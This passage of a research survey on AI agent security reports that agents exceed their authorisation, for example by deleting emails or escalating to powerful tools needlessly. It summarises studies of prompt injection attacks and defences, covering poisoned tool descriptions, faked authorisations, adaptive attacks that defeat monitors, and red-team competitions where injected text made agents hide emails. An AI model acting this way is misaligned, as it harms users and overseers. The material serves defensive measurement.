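These rates come from tests in which every ordinary tool returned an error the first time and worked the second time, so an agent that retried would always have succeeded. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios. It turned to one in 13 more after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had. An organisation whose tools rarely fail would presumably see its agents turn to powerful tools less often.

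General safety training helped little. When Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, Ministral-8B's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its needless use of high privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, needless use rose. Prompts telling agents to prefer weaker tools and to retry before escalating worked better, though they became less effective once tools began to fail.

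Training aimed at the problem reduced it the most. The researchers showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised early escalation. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The training scenarios had the same structure as the test scenarios, including a first error that a retry would fix, so the improvement might be smaller in other situations. A developer could also remove the three powerful tools, which none of the tasks here required.

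A still simpler experiment compares having some tools with having none. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told two older open models not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time or split a larger sum to get round the limit. In text alone, Llama 3.1 never proposed breaking the rule. With a working transfer tool, it broke the rule or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded. Because a model without tools can't transfer money, the experiment compares what a model writes with what it does. The result is a reason to test agents with their tools connected, but it has little bearing on the difference between ten tools and twenty.

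Agents with wide access also overreach, for example by deleting emails when the user only asked which ones to delete. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks of this kind from 44 real cases and deliberately left the unauthorised action possible. Across four models and 6,864 runs, agents exceeded their instructions 19.2% of the time. In matched comparisons, they did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall.

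Companies find it hard to keep an agent's permissions close to its instructions because the instructions change faster. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of agents that compete on shared systems, notes that companies grant permissions by role but assign tasks by the hour, which leaves every agent with far more access than its current work needs. When the researchers added a check that held agents to their assigned tasks, it blocked the overstepping and, where the task was winnable, most of the harm. Some harm remained because an agent could still put another at a disadvantage by misreporting the state of its own task, which required no extra access.

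### Showing an agent only the tools it needs next

One way to narrow access without taking tools away for good is to hide them until the agent needs them. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, designed software that chooses which tools the agent can see and call at each step:

1. The developer describes each tool by the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its risk. A risky tool also needs an authorisation, such as "recipient confirmed".
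2. The software searches for the cheapest chain of tools from the current state to the goal. Each tool costs 1 point, plus a penalty λ multiplied by its risk score. The score is 0 for reading, 1 for reversible changes and 4 for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.
3. The agent sees only the next tool in that chain.
4. If that tool is risky and the authorisation is missing, the software hides it and offers a tool that can obtain the authorisation. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for outside help.

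When a user asks the agent to answer an email about a budget, the tool for sending mail stays hidden from the agent until the recipient is confirmed. If the user only wants a summary, the tool stays hidden throughout the task.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 tasks with 100 tools. Their main test used a simple program in place of a language model, and the program obeyed every injection whose target tool it could see. The results therefore measure exposure alone, without any credit for a model's judgement:

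| What the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Attack success | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 26 | 100% | 100% | 29,875 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% | 3,414 |
| Every tool it could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% | 100% | 2,464 |
| Next useful tool, no authorisation check | 0.20 | 25% | 100% | 1,252 |
| Next useful tool, with the check (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% | 100% | 1,350 |

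Filtering tools by keyword hid about nine-tenths of the risky ones but stopped no attacks. An attacker needs one particular tool, and a filter that selects for relevance will often leave it visible. The number of visible tools is therefore a poor measure of danger, much as it was for Willison's trifecta. The token figures only estimate the length of the tool descriptions, but they point to a real saving, because an agent that sees fewer tools reads less at every step.

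The penalty has to be large enough to make the software prefer an authorised route. At λ = 0.5, the software sometimes planned a route through a dangerous shortcut, then hid the shortcut because nobody had authorised it, which left it with nothing to offer the agent. No attack succeeded, but the agent failed half of the tasks that needed an authorised action. At λ = 2, an irreversible tool adds 8 points to a route, so a longer, authorised route has a lower total.

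In tests with seven real language models, the authorisation check cut attack success from 25% to zero and raised average token use by about 17%. Without the check, the attack success rate was exactly 25% for every model, which is suspiciously uniform. The models may have had little chance to refuse, because the researchers forced them to choose a tool where the interface allowed it, and the filter left them very few tools to choose from. The protection also depends on attackers being unable to fake an authorisation. When injected text could set "recipient confirmed" by itself, attack success returned to 25%.

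Each new tool also needs an accurate description and risk label. Two people labelled the tools independently and settled disagreements by using the higher risk rating. This work seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of tools, but the researchers didn't record how long it took.

In other tests, hiding tools reduced attacks but in one case left the agent unable to do most of its work. *AgentSentry* (2026) compares a tool filter with other defences on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and similar tasks with injections. With the filter, average attack success fell to 5.58% for GPT-4o and 6.99% for GPT-3.5-turbo. It fell to zero for Qwen3-Max, but that agent completed only 6.19% of its tasks even without an attack. A fixed list of tools chosen at the start can easily leave out one that a later step needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also cites a review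 of a year of internal deployments, which found that agents with overly narrow permissions reasoned from incomplete information and that broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences.

The component that selects an agent's tools can also be attacked. In a small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) used a second model to select about 2.4 tools for each task. Attack success fell from 14.8% to zero over 108 runs per set-up, mostly because the tools the attacker wanted were no longer available. Rai then added a malicious tool whose description contained an instruction to choose it for every task. One language model, prompted to act as the selector, chose the malicious tool in all 39 tests, but ignored two gentler versions of the instruction.

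### How the danger changes as access grows

Most benchmarks fix the set of tools, so they can show that broad access is dangerous but not how much the danger grows as access broadens. An experiment on remembered approvals comes closest to measuring that growth. Many agents store a user's approval so that they don't have to ask again, and these permissions accumulate. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 508 AgentDojo attacks while varying only the number of earlier, legitimate tasks whose approvals the agent still held. One approval of a tool covered every later use of it.

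| Model | 0 earlier tasks | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 26.5% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 5.3% | 13.6% | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 4.2% | 10.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 4.7% | 7.1% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column is zero by design because the researchers counted any attack that triggered an approval prompt as stopped. This method doesn't account for approval fatigue.

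Attack success rises quickly at first and then flattens. For GPT-4.1, the approvals from a single task added 5.3 percentage points, while those from the last 32 tasks together added 1.6. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the curve by splitting attack success into three factors:

P(success) = P(agent attempts the action) × P(no prompt, given an attempt) × P(attack works, given no prompt)

At 64 tasks, the figures for GPT-4.1 are 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 0.279. The first factor hardly changed with the number of approvals, and the third had no steady trend. Nearly all the growth came from the second, which rose from 0 to 0.995 and could hardly go higher. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted a harmful action in only one of the 508 cases, so wider permissions could make little difference. The benefit of restricting an agent's access therefore depends heavily on how often the model falls for attacks.

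Attacks also succeeded more often when each approval covered more. After 64 earlier tasks, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 27.9% of the time if an approval covered a whole tool, 8.8% if it covered a limited group of resources and 2.9% if it covered one exact resource. No attacks succeeded when approvals expired at the end of each task, but the user then has to approve the same action again in the next task.

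Real products differ greatly in how fast permissions accumulate. The researchers measured the share of actions normally needing approval that could run without it after earlier tasks. In the coding agent Goose, the share was 100% after one task. In Google's Gemini CLI, it was 12% after one task and 84% after 64. In OpenAI's Codex, it was only 12% after 64. In live attacks on these three products, stored approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points. Some of these attacks replaced the program or file that an approved command used, without changing the command itself. Even a narrow approval can fail to prevent this.

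Adding tools is another way to broaden an agent's access, but there is less evidence about its effects. *SEAL* (2026) tests an attack that plants a trigger in a tool's description. A trigger tuned for an agent with 3 tools worked moderately well with 4 or 5 and not at all with 20. A trigger tuned on larger tool sets succeeded 66.67% of the time with 20 tools. The test covered one small model in one scenario, but it suggests that extra tools can hinder an attack until the attacker adapts it.

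Rai varied the number of tools much more widely, testing 42, 200, and 2,000 on the same ten tasks. When the agent read every tool's description at each turn, it used about 16,000 tokens per task with 42 tools and 148,000 with 200. With 2,000, the descriptions no longer fit in the model's context. When the agent could search for tools and call them from a short script, token use rose only from about 4,100 to 11,900 as the number of tools grew 48-fold. In the model cost = s^a / k^b, that growth would correspond to a ≈ 0.28. However, these tokens were used to find and call tools, not to protect them, and the added tools were distractors that no task needed. The result does show how much the design can change the growth rate.

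No published experiment seems to have measured the exponent a for security work, and the growth of damage is just as poorly measured. Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept the attackers' goals fixed, so their curve shows only the chance of success. Suppose that an agent using GPT-4.1 went from 16 remembered tasks to 64 while the amount of private data it could reach doubled. The attack success rate would rise from 23.2% to 27.9%, a factor of 1.2. If the damage from each success doubled with the data, expected loss would rise by a factor of 2.4, and the attack success rate would not reflect most of that increase.

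## Experiments on what defences cost in time, tokens and completed work

Researchers measure the overhead of a defence against prompt injection by running the same simulated tasks with and without it. These tests cover two of the four parts of security overhead, running costs and useful work blocked, but provide almost no data on engineering hours or human attention.

### How a benchmark scores a defence

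AgentDojo, which supplied the attacks in the experiment on remembered approvals, has 97 user tasks in banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. The version that *AgentSentry* uses combines them with attackers' goals to make 949 attack cases. After each run, a program looks for the tool calls that the user's task required and, where possible, inspects the state of the simulated accounts. It checks for the attacker's goal in the same way. The results give four measures:

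- **Utility without an attack:** the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- **Utility under attack:** the share it completes when an injection is present.
- **Attack success rate:** the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- **Overhead:** the extra time and tokens that the defence uses.

None of these measures means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and costs almost nothing to run. Definitions also vary between papers. *AgentSentry* counts a task as completed under attack only if the agent also didn't carry out the attacker's goal, which other papers don't require.

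### Eleven defences on the same tasks

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new defence with ten existing ones on 92 of AgentDojo's user tasks and 882 attack cases. The table gives the results for agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attack success is an average over four fixed attack texts.

| Defence | Method | Utility without an attack | Attack success | Seconds per task, under attack |
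|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.61% | 16.89% | 11.48 |
| PI Detector | Small classifier | 32.61% | 3.63% | 8.59 |
| PromptGuard | Small classifier | 40.22% | 9.63% | 10.08 |
| PIGuard | Small classifier | 34.78% | 0.85% | 6.66 |
| DataSentinel | Trained detector | 51.09% | 13.95% | 25.82 |
| PromptArmor | General model deletes instructions | 54.35% | 0.54% | 21.05 |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 61.96% | 15.19% | 14.06 |
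| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | 56.52% | 18.26% | 12.56 |
| MELON | Re-runs without the user's request | 54.35% | 0.26% | 16.55 |
| AttriGuard | Re-runs on neutralised text | 67.39% | 0.00% | 32.40 |
| IPIGuard | Plans first, reads freely | 73.91% | 3.43% | 102.91 |
| CaMeL | Plans first, strictly | 38.04% | 0.00% | 165.47 |

He and colleagues measured these times during one of the attacks, so they don't describe ordinary use. The undefended agent spent part of its 11.48 seconds on the attacker's task, and a defence that cuts tasks short looks fast.

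### Detectors and prompt wording

A detector reads each tool result before the agent does and removes whatever looks like an injection. With PI Detector, the agent completed 30 of the 92 ordinary tasks, down from 53 without it. It also ran faster than the undefended agent, which He and colleagues attribute to its having less text to read. Emails and shared documents often contain harmless instructions, which a small classifier has trouble telling from planted ones. In *AgentSentry*'s tests, such a classifier intervened in 61% to 65% of ordinary tasks, depending on the agent's model.

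PromptArmor does the same job by simply prompting a general-purpose language model to delete injected instructions. With this defence, the agent completed 50 tasks and almost no fixed attacks succeeded, but the time per task nearly doubled. The defender can therefore choose between using more computing power and completing fewer tasks.

Changes to the prompt add less overhead. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, and spotlighting marks which text came from outside. The agent completed four more ordinary tasks with sandwiching than with no defence, seemingly because the repetition kept it on task. Neither method improved security much. The planted text stays in the model's context, and on Gemini each method changed the attack success rate by less than two percentage points.

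### Re-running the agent on neutralised text

Some defences leave the incoming text alone and test what causes each action. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, the outside text must be driving them, and MELON raises an alarm. AttriGuard keeps the request and weakens the outside text instead:

1. The agent reads the original text and proposes a tool call as usual.
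2. A second model rewrites the outside text so that it informs without instructing. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The agent chooses its next call again, with the same request and the same past actions but with the rewritten text.
4. If the same call comes up, the software runs it. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the request. If the call has disappeared, the software blocks it and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

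Both runs keep the same past actions so that they don't diverge for harmless reasons. The rewritten text is used only for the check, because rewriting may remove details that the task needs. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent that worked from the rewritten text alone completed 61.76% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.59% under the normal design. With milder rewriting, the completion rate was 76.47%, but 12.17% of attacks succeeded. Stopping those attacks therefore lowered task completion by about six percentage points, and the check also required extra model calls.

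On Gemini, the agent with AttriGuard completed nine more ordinary tasks than the undefended one. He et al. report that AttriGuard generally lowers utility by about 3%, so some of this gain may be luck.

### Isolating planning from untrusted data

CaMeL fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text and enforces that sequence, so planted text can't add a step. The agents in the GrantBox tests also planned first, but they could depart from their plans. No attack succeeded against CaMeL. However, the agent completed only 35 of the 92 tasks because many tasks depend on what it finds along the way. Each task also took about 14 times as long.

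IPIGuard also works out in advance which tools the task needs and in what order, but it lets the agent use any read-only tool at any time. This makes more attacks possible but also allows more useful work. The agent completed 68 tasks, 15 more than with no defence. When He and colleagues looked into why, they found that Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time, which ended the run. It stalled less often when it had an explicit order of steps.

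A safeguard can improve an agent's work by correcting a weakness unrelated to security. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection, raised utility from 59.78% to 78.26%, largely because the training corrected small formatting errors in the model's tool calls. Users benefit from such gains, but a developer could probably get them without the defence, so they don't mean the protection itself has no drawbacks. The gains also don't carry over to every model. IPIGuard lowered utility slightly on Llama 3.3 and by three to eight percentage points on the three models in *AgentSentry*.

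In another design, the benefit comes from the protection itself. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, keep raw tool results away from the main agent altogether:

1. The main agent calls a tool and states what form the answer should take, such as a date and a name.
2. A temporary worker agent reads the result and fills in those fields. It sees neither the user's request nor the main agent's history.
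3. If the worker wants to use another tool that could change something, a checking model first compares the call with the user's request. Like the checker in Claude Code, it doesn't see the outside text.
4. If the checker refuses, another model removes instructions from the tool result and the worker starts again.
5. The main agent receives only the completed fields.

With GPT-4o-mini, this defence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 30.66% to 0.78%. Utility without an attack rose from 63.54% to 64.36%, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the main agent having less clutter to read. Token use for the whole benchmark roughly quadrupled, from 0.82 million to 3.25 million. When the researchers removed the checker and cleaned every tool result instead, attack success fell further, to 0.18%, but utility dropped to 50.85%.

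### Attackers who adapt

Fixed attack texts can make a defence that adds little time look more effective than it is. On Gemini, MELON let through under 1% of them and added five seconds per task. In adaptive attacks that He and colleagues then ran on a random sample of 61 cases, a language model revised the injection after each failure, using a description of the defence and a record of which tool calls it had blocked. The model had up to 200 attempts per case.

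| Defence, on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.92% | 52.46% |
| PromptArmor | 0.00% | 29.51% |
| MELON | 0.00% | 81.97% |
| AttriGuard | 0.00% | 6.56% |

The attacks on MELON succeeded in 50 of the 61 cases (82%), and half of those took no more than about ten attempts. With 500 attempts per case, the success rate against MELON rose to 90.16%, while the rate against AttriGuard stayed the same. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The final injections only mentioned that more information was available there, and the agent looked it up as a sensible part of the user's task.

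Few real attackers would know this much about the defence or get to watch it work. But the time defences add should be compared at similar levels of protection, and the fixed attacks were a misleading measure of protection. AttriGuard added 21 seconds to MELON's five, but provided far more protection. This comparison is slightly biased towards AttriGuard, because the adaptive test used a stricter rewriting setting than the timing test.

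Developers also tend to find that their own defence is the best. In *AgentSentry*'s tests of AttriGuard on other models, an average of 1.54% to 7.26% of fixed attacks succeeded, and AttriGuard intervened in 21% to 26% of ordinary tasks. The paper's own defence stopped all the fixed attacks and 17 of the 19 specially adapted attacks that had worked on an undefended agent. The two that got through planted a false recipient as an ordinary-looking fact, so there was no instruction to remove.

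### Tasks that depend on outside text

Most AgentDojo tasks are short, and the user's request contains nearly everything the agent needs to know. This favours defences that ignore or delete outside text. In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a harder benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer and sometimes require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties.

The defence has the agent predict which tools it will probably need next. If the agent then chooses a different tool, or if the details of a tool call match something in the outside text, the software finds the passages responsible, and a checking model decides whether they are malicious. The software hides only the passages that the model judges malicious, and the agent chooses again. The results below are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with cost in millions of tokens, weighted by price.

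| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Cost | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.36% | 51.07% | 15.50 | 53.50 |
| Tool filter | 5.36% | 5.89% | 0.78 | 24.60 |
| Sandwiching | 38.39% | 34.82% | 14.68 | 65.70 |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 0.89% | 1.43% | 22.56 | 100.98 |
| CaMeL | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.94 | 212.19 |
| DRIFT (adjustable plan) | 19.11% | 3.57% | 19.83 | 236.80 |
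| ActGuard | 47.50% | 2.14% | 19.48 | 105.74 |

Filtering tools was by far the cheapest option, at 5% of the undefended cost, but the agent completed hardly any tasks. Even per completed task, it cost only a third as much as no defence, presumably because the agent gave up early on most tasks and finished only a few short ones. A company would see that the filter was a poor choice only if it also counted the value of the unfinished work.

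ActGuard cost 26% more than no defence, but the agent completed 34% more tasks, so the cost per completed task fell slightly. This result holds only when every task contains an attack, because much of the gain comes from work that the attacks would otherwise have disrupted. The small classifier nearly doubled the time per task here and the agent completed no tasks, although the same classifier had made the agent faster on AgentDojo.

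A wider survey found the same weakness in most published defences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, sorted 41 defences from papers available by October 2025 according to the costs they impose:

- 33 need extra computation, and 18 of these rely heavily on an additional language model.
- 7 require developers to restructure the agent, and 4 require them to replace its model.
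- 10 need a person to do something, such as writing a policy or approving a transfer of data.
- 34 cannot handle tasks in which the user authorises the agent to act on what it finds, such as following the instructions in a project's README file.

These counts reflect the work of building defences and the human attention they need, which the benchmarks leave out, but don't measure the hours either takes. The survey also timed eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. With Task Shield, which uses a model to check that each action serves the user's request, the agent took about three times as long as with no defence. With Progent, which enforces rules about permitted tool calls, it took 21% less time than with no defence, which Wang, Li and colleagues attribute to early refusals. The agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks with Progent.

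### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so most of the time and tokens spent on checks go to checks that find nothing. *AgentSentry* is unusual in measuring ordinary tasks separately from attacked ones. Whenever a tool returns a result, the AgentSentry software works out what the agent would do next with and without the user's request, and with and without the suspicious parts of the outside text. If the proposed action depends on those parts, the software removes them and the agent continues.

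On attacked tasks with Qwen3-Max, an agent with this defence took 1.90 times as long as one with no defence and used 1.99 times as many tokens. On ordinary tasks, the figures were 2.22 and 2.51. The relative overhead is lower under attack because the defence saves some time and tokens by keeping the agent from doing the attacker's work. Timings taken only under attack, like those for AttriGuard, may therefore understate the slowdown in everyday use.

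The extra work also helps the agent complete more tasks. In one set of office tasks under attack, the agent completed 92.32% with the full defence, which let it continue from cleaned text after each alarm, and 55.36% when it had to stop at each alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

Defences can be far cheaper when they check small pieces of text. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, studied agents that store memories of past conversations, where an attacker might plant something for the agent to recall later. He ran four defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks:

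| Defence | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Search for suspicious phrases | 0% | Nothing |
| Check of where text came from | 0% | Nothing |
| Model screens each message before storage | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Model screens each memory on retrieval | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four together | 4.5% | Both kinds |

None of the defences detectably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, though the experiment could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. When Bhowmik combined the defences, the total token overhead was the sum of their separate overheads. The two zeros are weak evidence because the conversations contained nothing to trigger those defences. For example, the origin check blocks text that doesn't come from the user, but all the text in these conversations did.

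Screening retrieved memories also interfered with the agent in ways that accuracy scores did not show. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. The agent could usually answer anyway, but it might do worse on a task that depended on a single stored fact. An earlier version of the study reported that this defence lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but most of that drop came from an accidental change of model between the defended and undefended runs. Many comparisons of defences depend on differences of this size, so a similar error could easily reverse a ranking.

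### Longer tasks and more tools

If broad access increases security work, overhead should rise as an agent gets more tools. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test of this. Its defence, Tool-Guard, deals with poisoned tool descriptions, such as a weather tool's description that includes an instruction to send an email first. At each step, the planning model chooses separately from two groups of tools, without access to the other group's descriptions. Two further checks test whether the chosen call fits the request and whether its details have a legitimate source. If a call fails a check, its tool moves to the other group, away from the description that may have prompted the call, and the agent plans again.

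They reported the time per ordinary task for each part of AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini. Dividing the defended times by the undefended ones gives the slowdown:

| Task set | Tools | Undefended | With Tool-Guard | Slowdown with Tool-Guard | Slowdown with DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 11 | 3.97 s | 14.77 s | 3.7 times | 8.5 times |
| Slack | 11 | 5.76 s | 25.03 s | 4.3 times | 9.0 times |
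| Travel | 24 | 11.68 s | 40.48 s | 3.5 times | 7.0 times |
| Office work | 27 | 6.02 s | 20.70 s | 3.4 times | 6.9 times |

The slowdown was no greater with 24 or 27 tools than with 11. Tool-Guard added the most time, almost 29 seconds, to the travel tasks, which also took longest without a defence. For defences that check every step, the added time seems to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task, whatever the number of tools. These results are only weak evidence about the exponent a, because the four sets contain different tasks and even 27 tools is a small number for a company's agent. If users give an agent more tools so that it can take on longer jobs, the total added time will still rise. Token use grew by about 45%, much less than time did, so a company would notice the delay more than the added expense.

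False alarms may ruin a larger share of long tasks than of short ones. Suppose a defence wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls, independently of one another, and one blocked call ruins the task. A task with three calls would then succeed 97% of the time, but one with 18 calls only 83%. Tests of AttriGuard on Llama 3.3 by He and colleagues found something like this. Utility fell by about 20% on travel tasks, which needed up to 18 calls, but barely changed on most other tasks.

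Protection can also weaken over a long task. A separate test in *AgentSentry* used attacks that took effect only after a delay, passed through stored memory or arrived in pieces. Eleven of these 96 attacks succeeded, compared with none of the 949 standard ones, and the defence worked best when the delay was short. Stopping them all would presumably take more checking.

Defences that plan everything in advance do especially badly on long tasks. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that a full plan matched the agent's later actions in only 10% to 16% of attack-free cases, while predictions of just the next tools were right in 59% to 72%. DRIFT did about as well as ActGuard on AgentDojo but completed less than half as many tasks on AgentDyn.

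AgentSys completed about 29% more of the tasks that needed over three tool calls than the undefended agent did, and about 11% fewer of the shorter ones. An undefended agent accumulates more irrelevant text as a task goes on, so keeping that text out helps more on longer tasks. Wen and colleagues also argue that the overhead depends mainly on how often the agent tries to change something, because the checker ignores calls that only read. They report overhead as a single total for the whole benchmark, which doesn't test this claim.

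### Whether a better model reduces the cost

*AgentSentry* provides the most direct comparison because it ran the same defences on three models. Without a defence, GPT-3.5-turbo completed 72.16% of ordinary tasks, GPT-4o 78.35% and Qwen3-Max 85.57%. The table shows how many percentage points each defence added to or took from these rates.

| Defence | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
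| AgentSentry | +3.1 | −2.1 | −5.2 |
| AttriGuard | −1.0 | −5.2 | −9.3 |
| IPIGuard | −3.1 | −7.2 | −8.3 |
| Task Shield | −3.1 | −7.2 | −9.3 |
| MELON | −4.1 | −21.7 | −11.3 |
| Small classifier | −36.1 | −37.1 | −30.9 |
| Tool filter | +1.0 | −6.2 | −79.4 |

Most of the defences reduced useful work more for the strongest model, Qwen3-Max, than for the weakest, GPT-3.5-turbo. This is probably because a capable model completes difficult tasks that a weak one would fail anyway, and those tasks give a defence more chances to interfere. With every defence except the tool filter, though, Qwen3-Max still completed more tasks than GPT-3.5-turbo did with the same defence.

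AgentSentry's row comes closest to measuring the exponent b, because no attack succeeded on any of the three models, so protection was about equal. The amount of work blocked rose with capability, which would make b negative for that part of the overhead. But the changes are only two to five tasks out of 97, far too few to confirm this.

A better model did not clearly reduce the defences' overhead either. With AttriGuard, the agent took 2.8 times as long as with no defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.9 times as long on Llama 3.3. With IPIGuard, it took nine times as long and wrote about eight times as much text on Gemini, but took under four times as long on Llama.

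A better model helps more clearly when it does the checking. Wang, Gu and colleagues replaced the checking model in ActGuard, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5-mini and kept the rest of the defence the same. The share of tasks completed under attack rose from 23.96% to 47.50%, and the share completed without an attack rose from 43.33% to 48.33%. The attack success rate hardly changed, moving from 1.60% to 2.14%. The main difference was that the newer checker flagged fewer harmless passages. When it flagged a passage as malicious, it was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 69% for the older one.

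Most of these tests ran agents on small or old models. The survey's timings, the Tool-Guard timings and the main AgentSys results all come from GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, and GPT-3.5-turbo is older still. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is recent but is a light model built for low cost. A stronger agent might vary less between repeated runs and so trigger fewer false alarms in defences like AttriGuard, as the contrast between Gemini and Llama on travel tasks suggests. But it would also take on longer jobs than any in AgentDojo, and false alarms accumulate over longer jobs.

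## Red-teaming evidence on whether more capable models resist prompt injection

A model that reliably ignored planted instructions would make many of these defences unnecessary. A company would not have to run an agent twice on every email to check whether the email had influenced it, and connecting another untrusted source would add little danger. Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, is the main way to test how reliably models ignore such instructions. The results depend on the attackers as well as the model, so two models' attack success rates are comparable only if similar attackers made a similar effort against each.

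### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded.

In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if that text makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, without any sign in the reply that something is wrong. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model judged whether the reply hid them.

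Hiding the attack made the task harder, but participants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Gray Swan also asked suppliers to switch off their injection filters, so the results apply to the models without external safeguards.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants' attacks succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Opus in 13.

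Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against more capable models. But if there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). Thirteen models are too few to show whether capability helps, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7, a strong correlation between capability and resistance, to +0.3, a modest correlation in the opposite direction.

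Comparing individual models shows more clearly that capability is a poor guide to resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. That looks like a benefit of capability, though Anthropic may also have trained its larger models more thoroughly against attacks.

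The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks again on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost perfectly secure.

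### Agents with a shell

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents with shell access on 40 longer jobs, such as debugging a program or deploying a system. It planted 56 kinds of attack in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output, and collected 26,220 runs under attack with no defences in place. A language model judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions.

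On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, was −0.28, which is close to the figure from the competition and just as inconclusive.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano at 8.4% each. But a spending limit cut Sonnet's runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that its figure "should not be read as robustness". They found concrete traces of an attack, such as stolen files, in 11.4% of Sonnet's runs.

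GPT-5-Nano did much better than the larger GPT-5, at 26.3%. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a prerequisite for the job and carried it out along with the user's request. It completed the user's request in 94.3% of attacked runs, but its ability to finish long jobs also helped it complete the attacker's task. The later GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 12.6%, so large models don't always have this weakness.

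The software around a model also affects whether prompt injection succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple test agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex, where only 22.4% succeeded. Some of that drop would have happened even in the test agent, because an attack that works once doesn't always work again.

### Injections on real web pages

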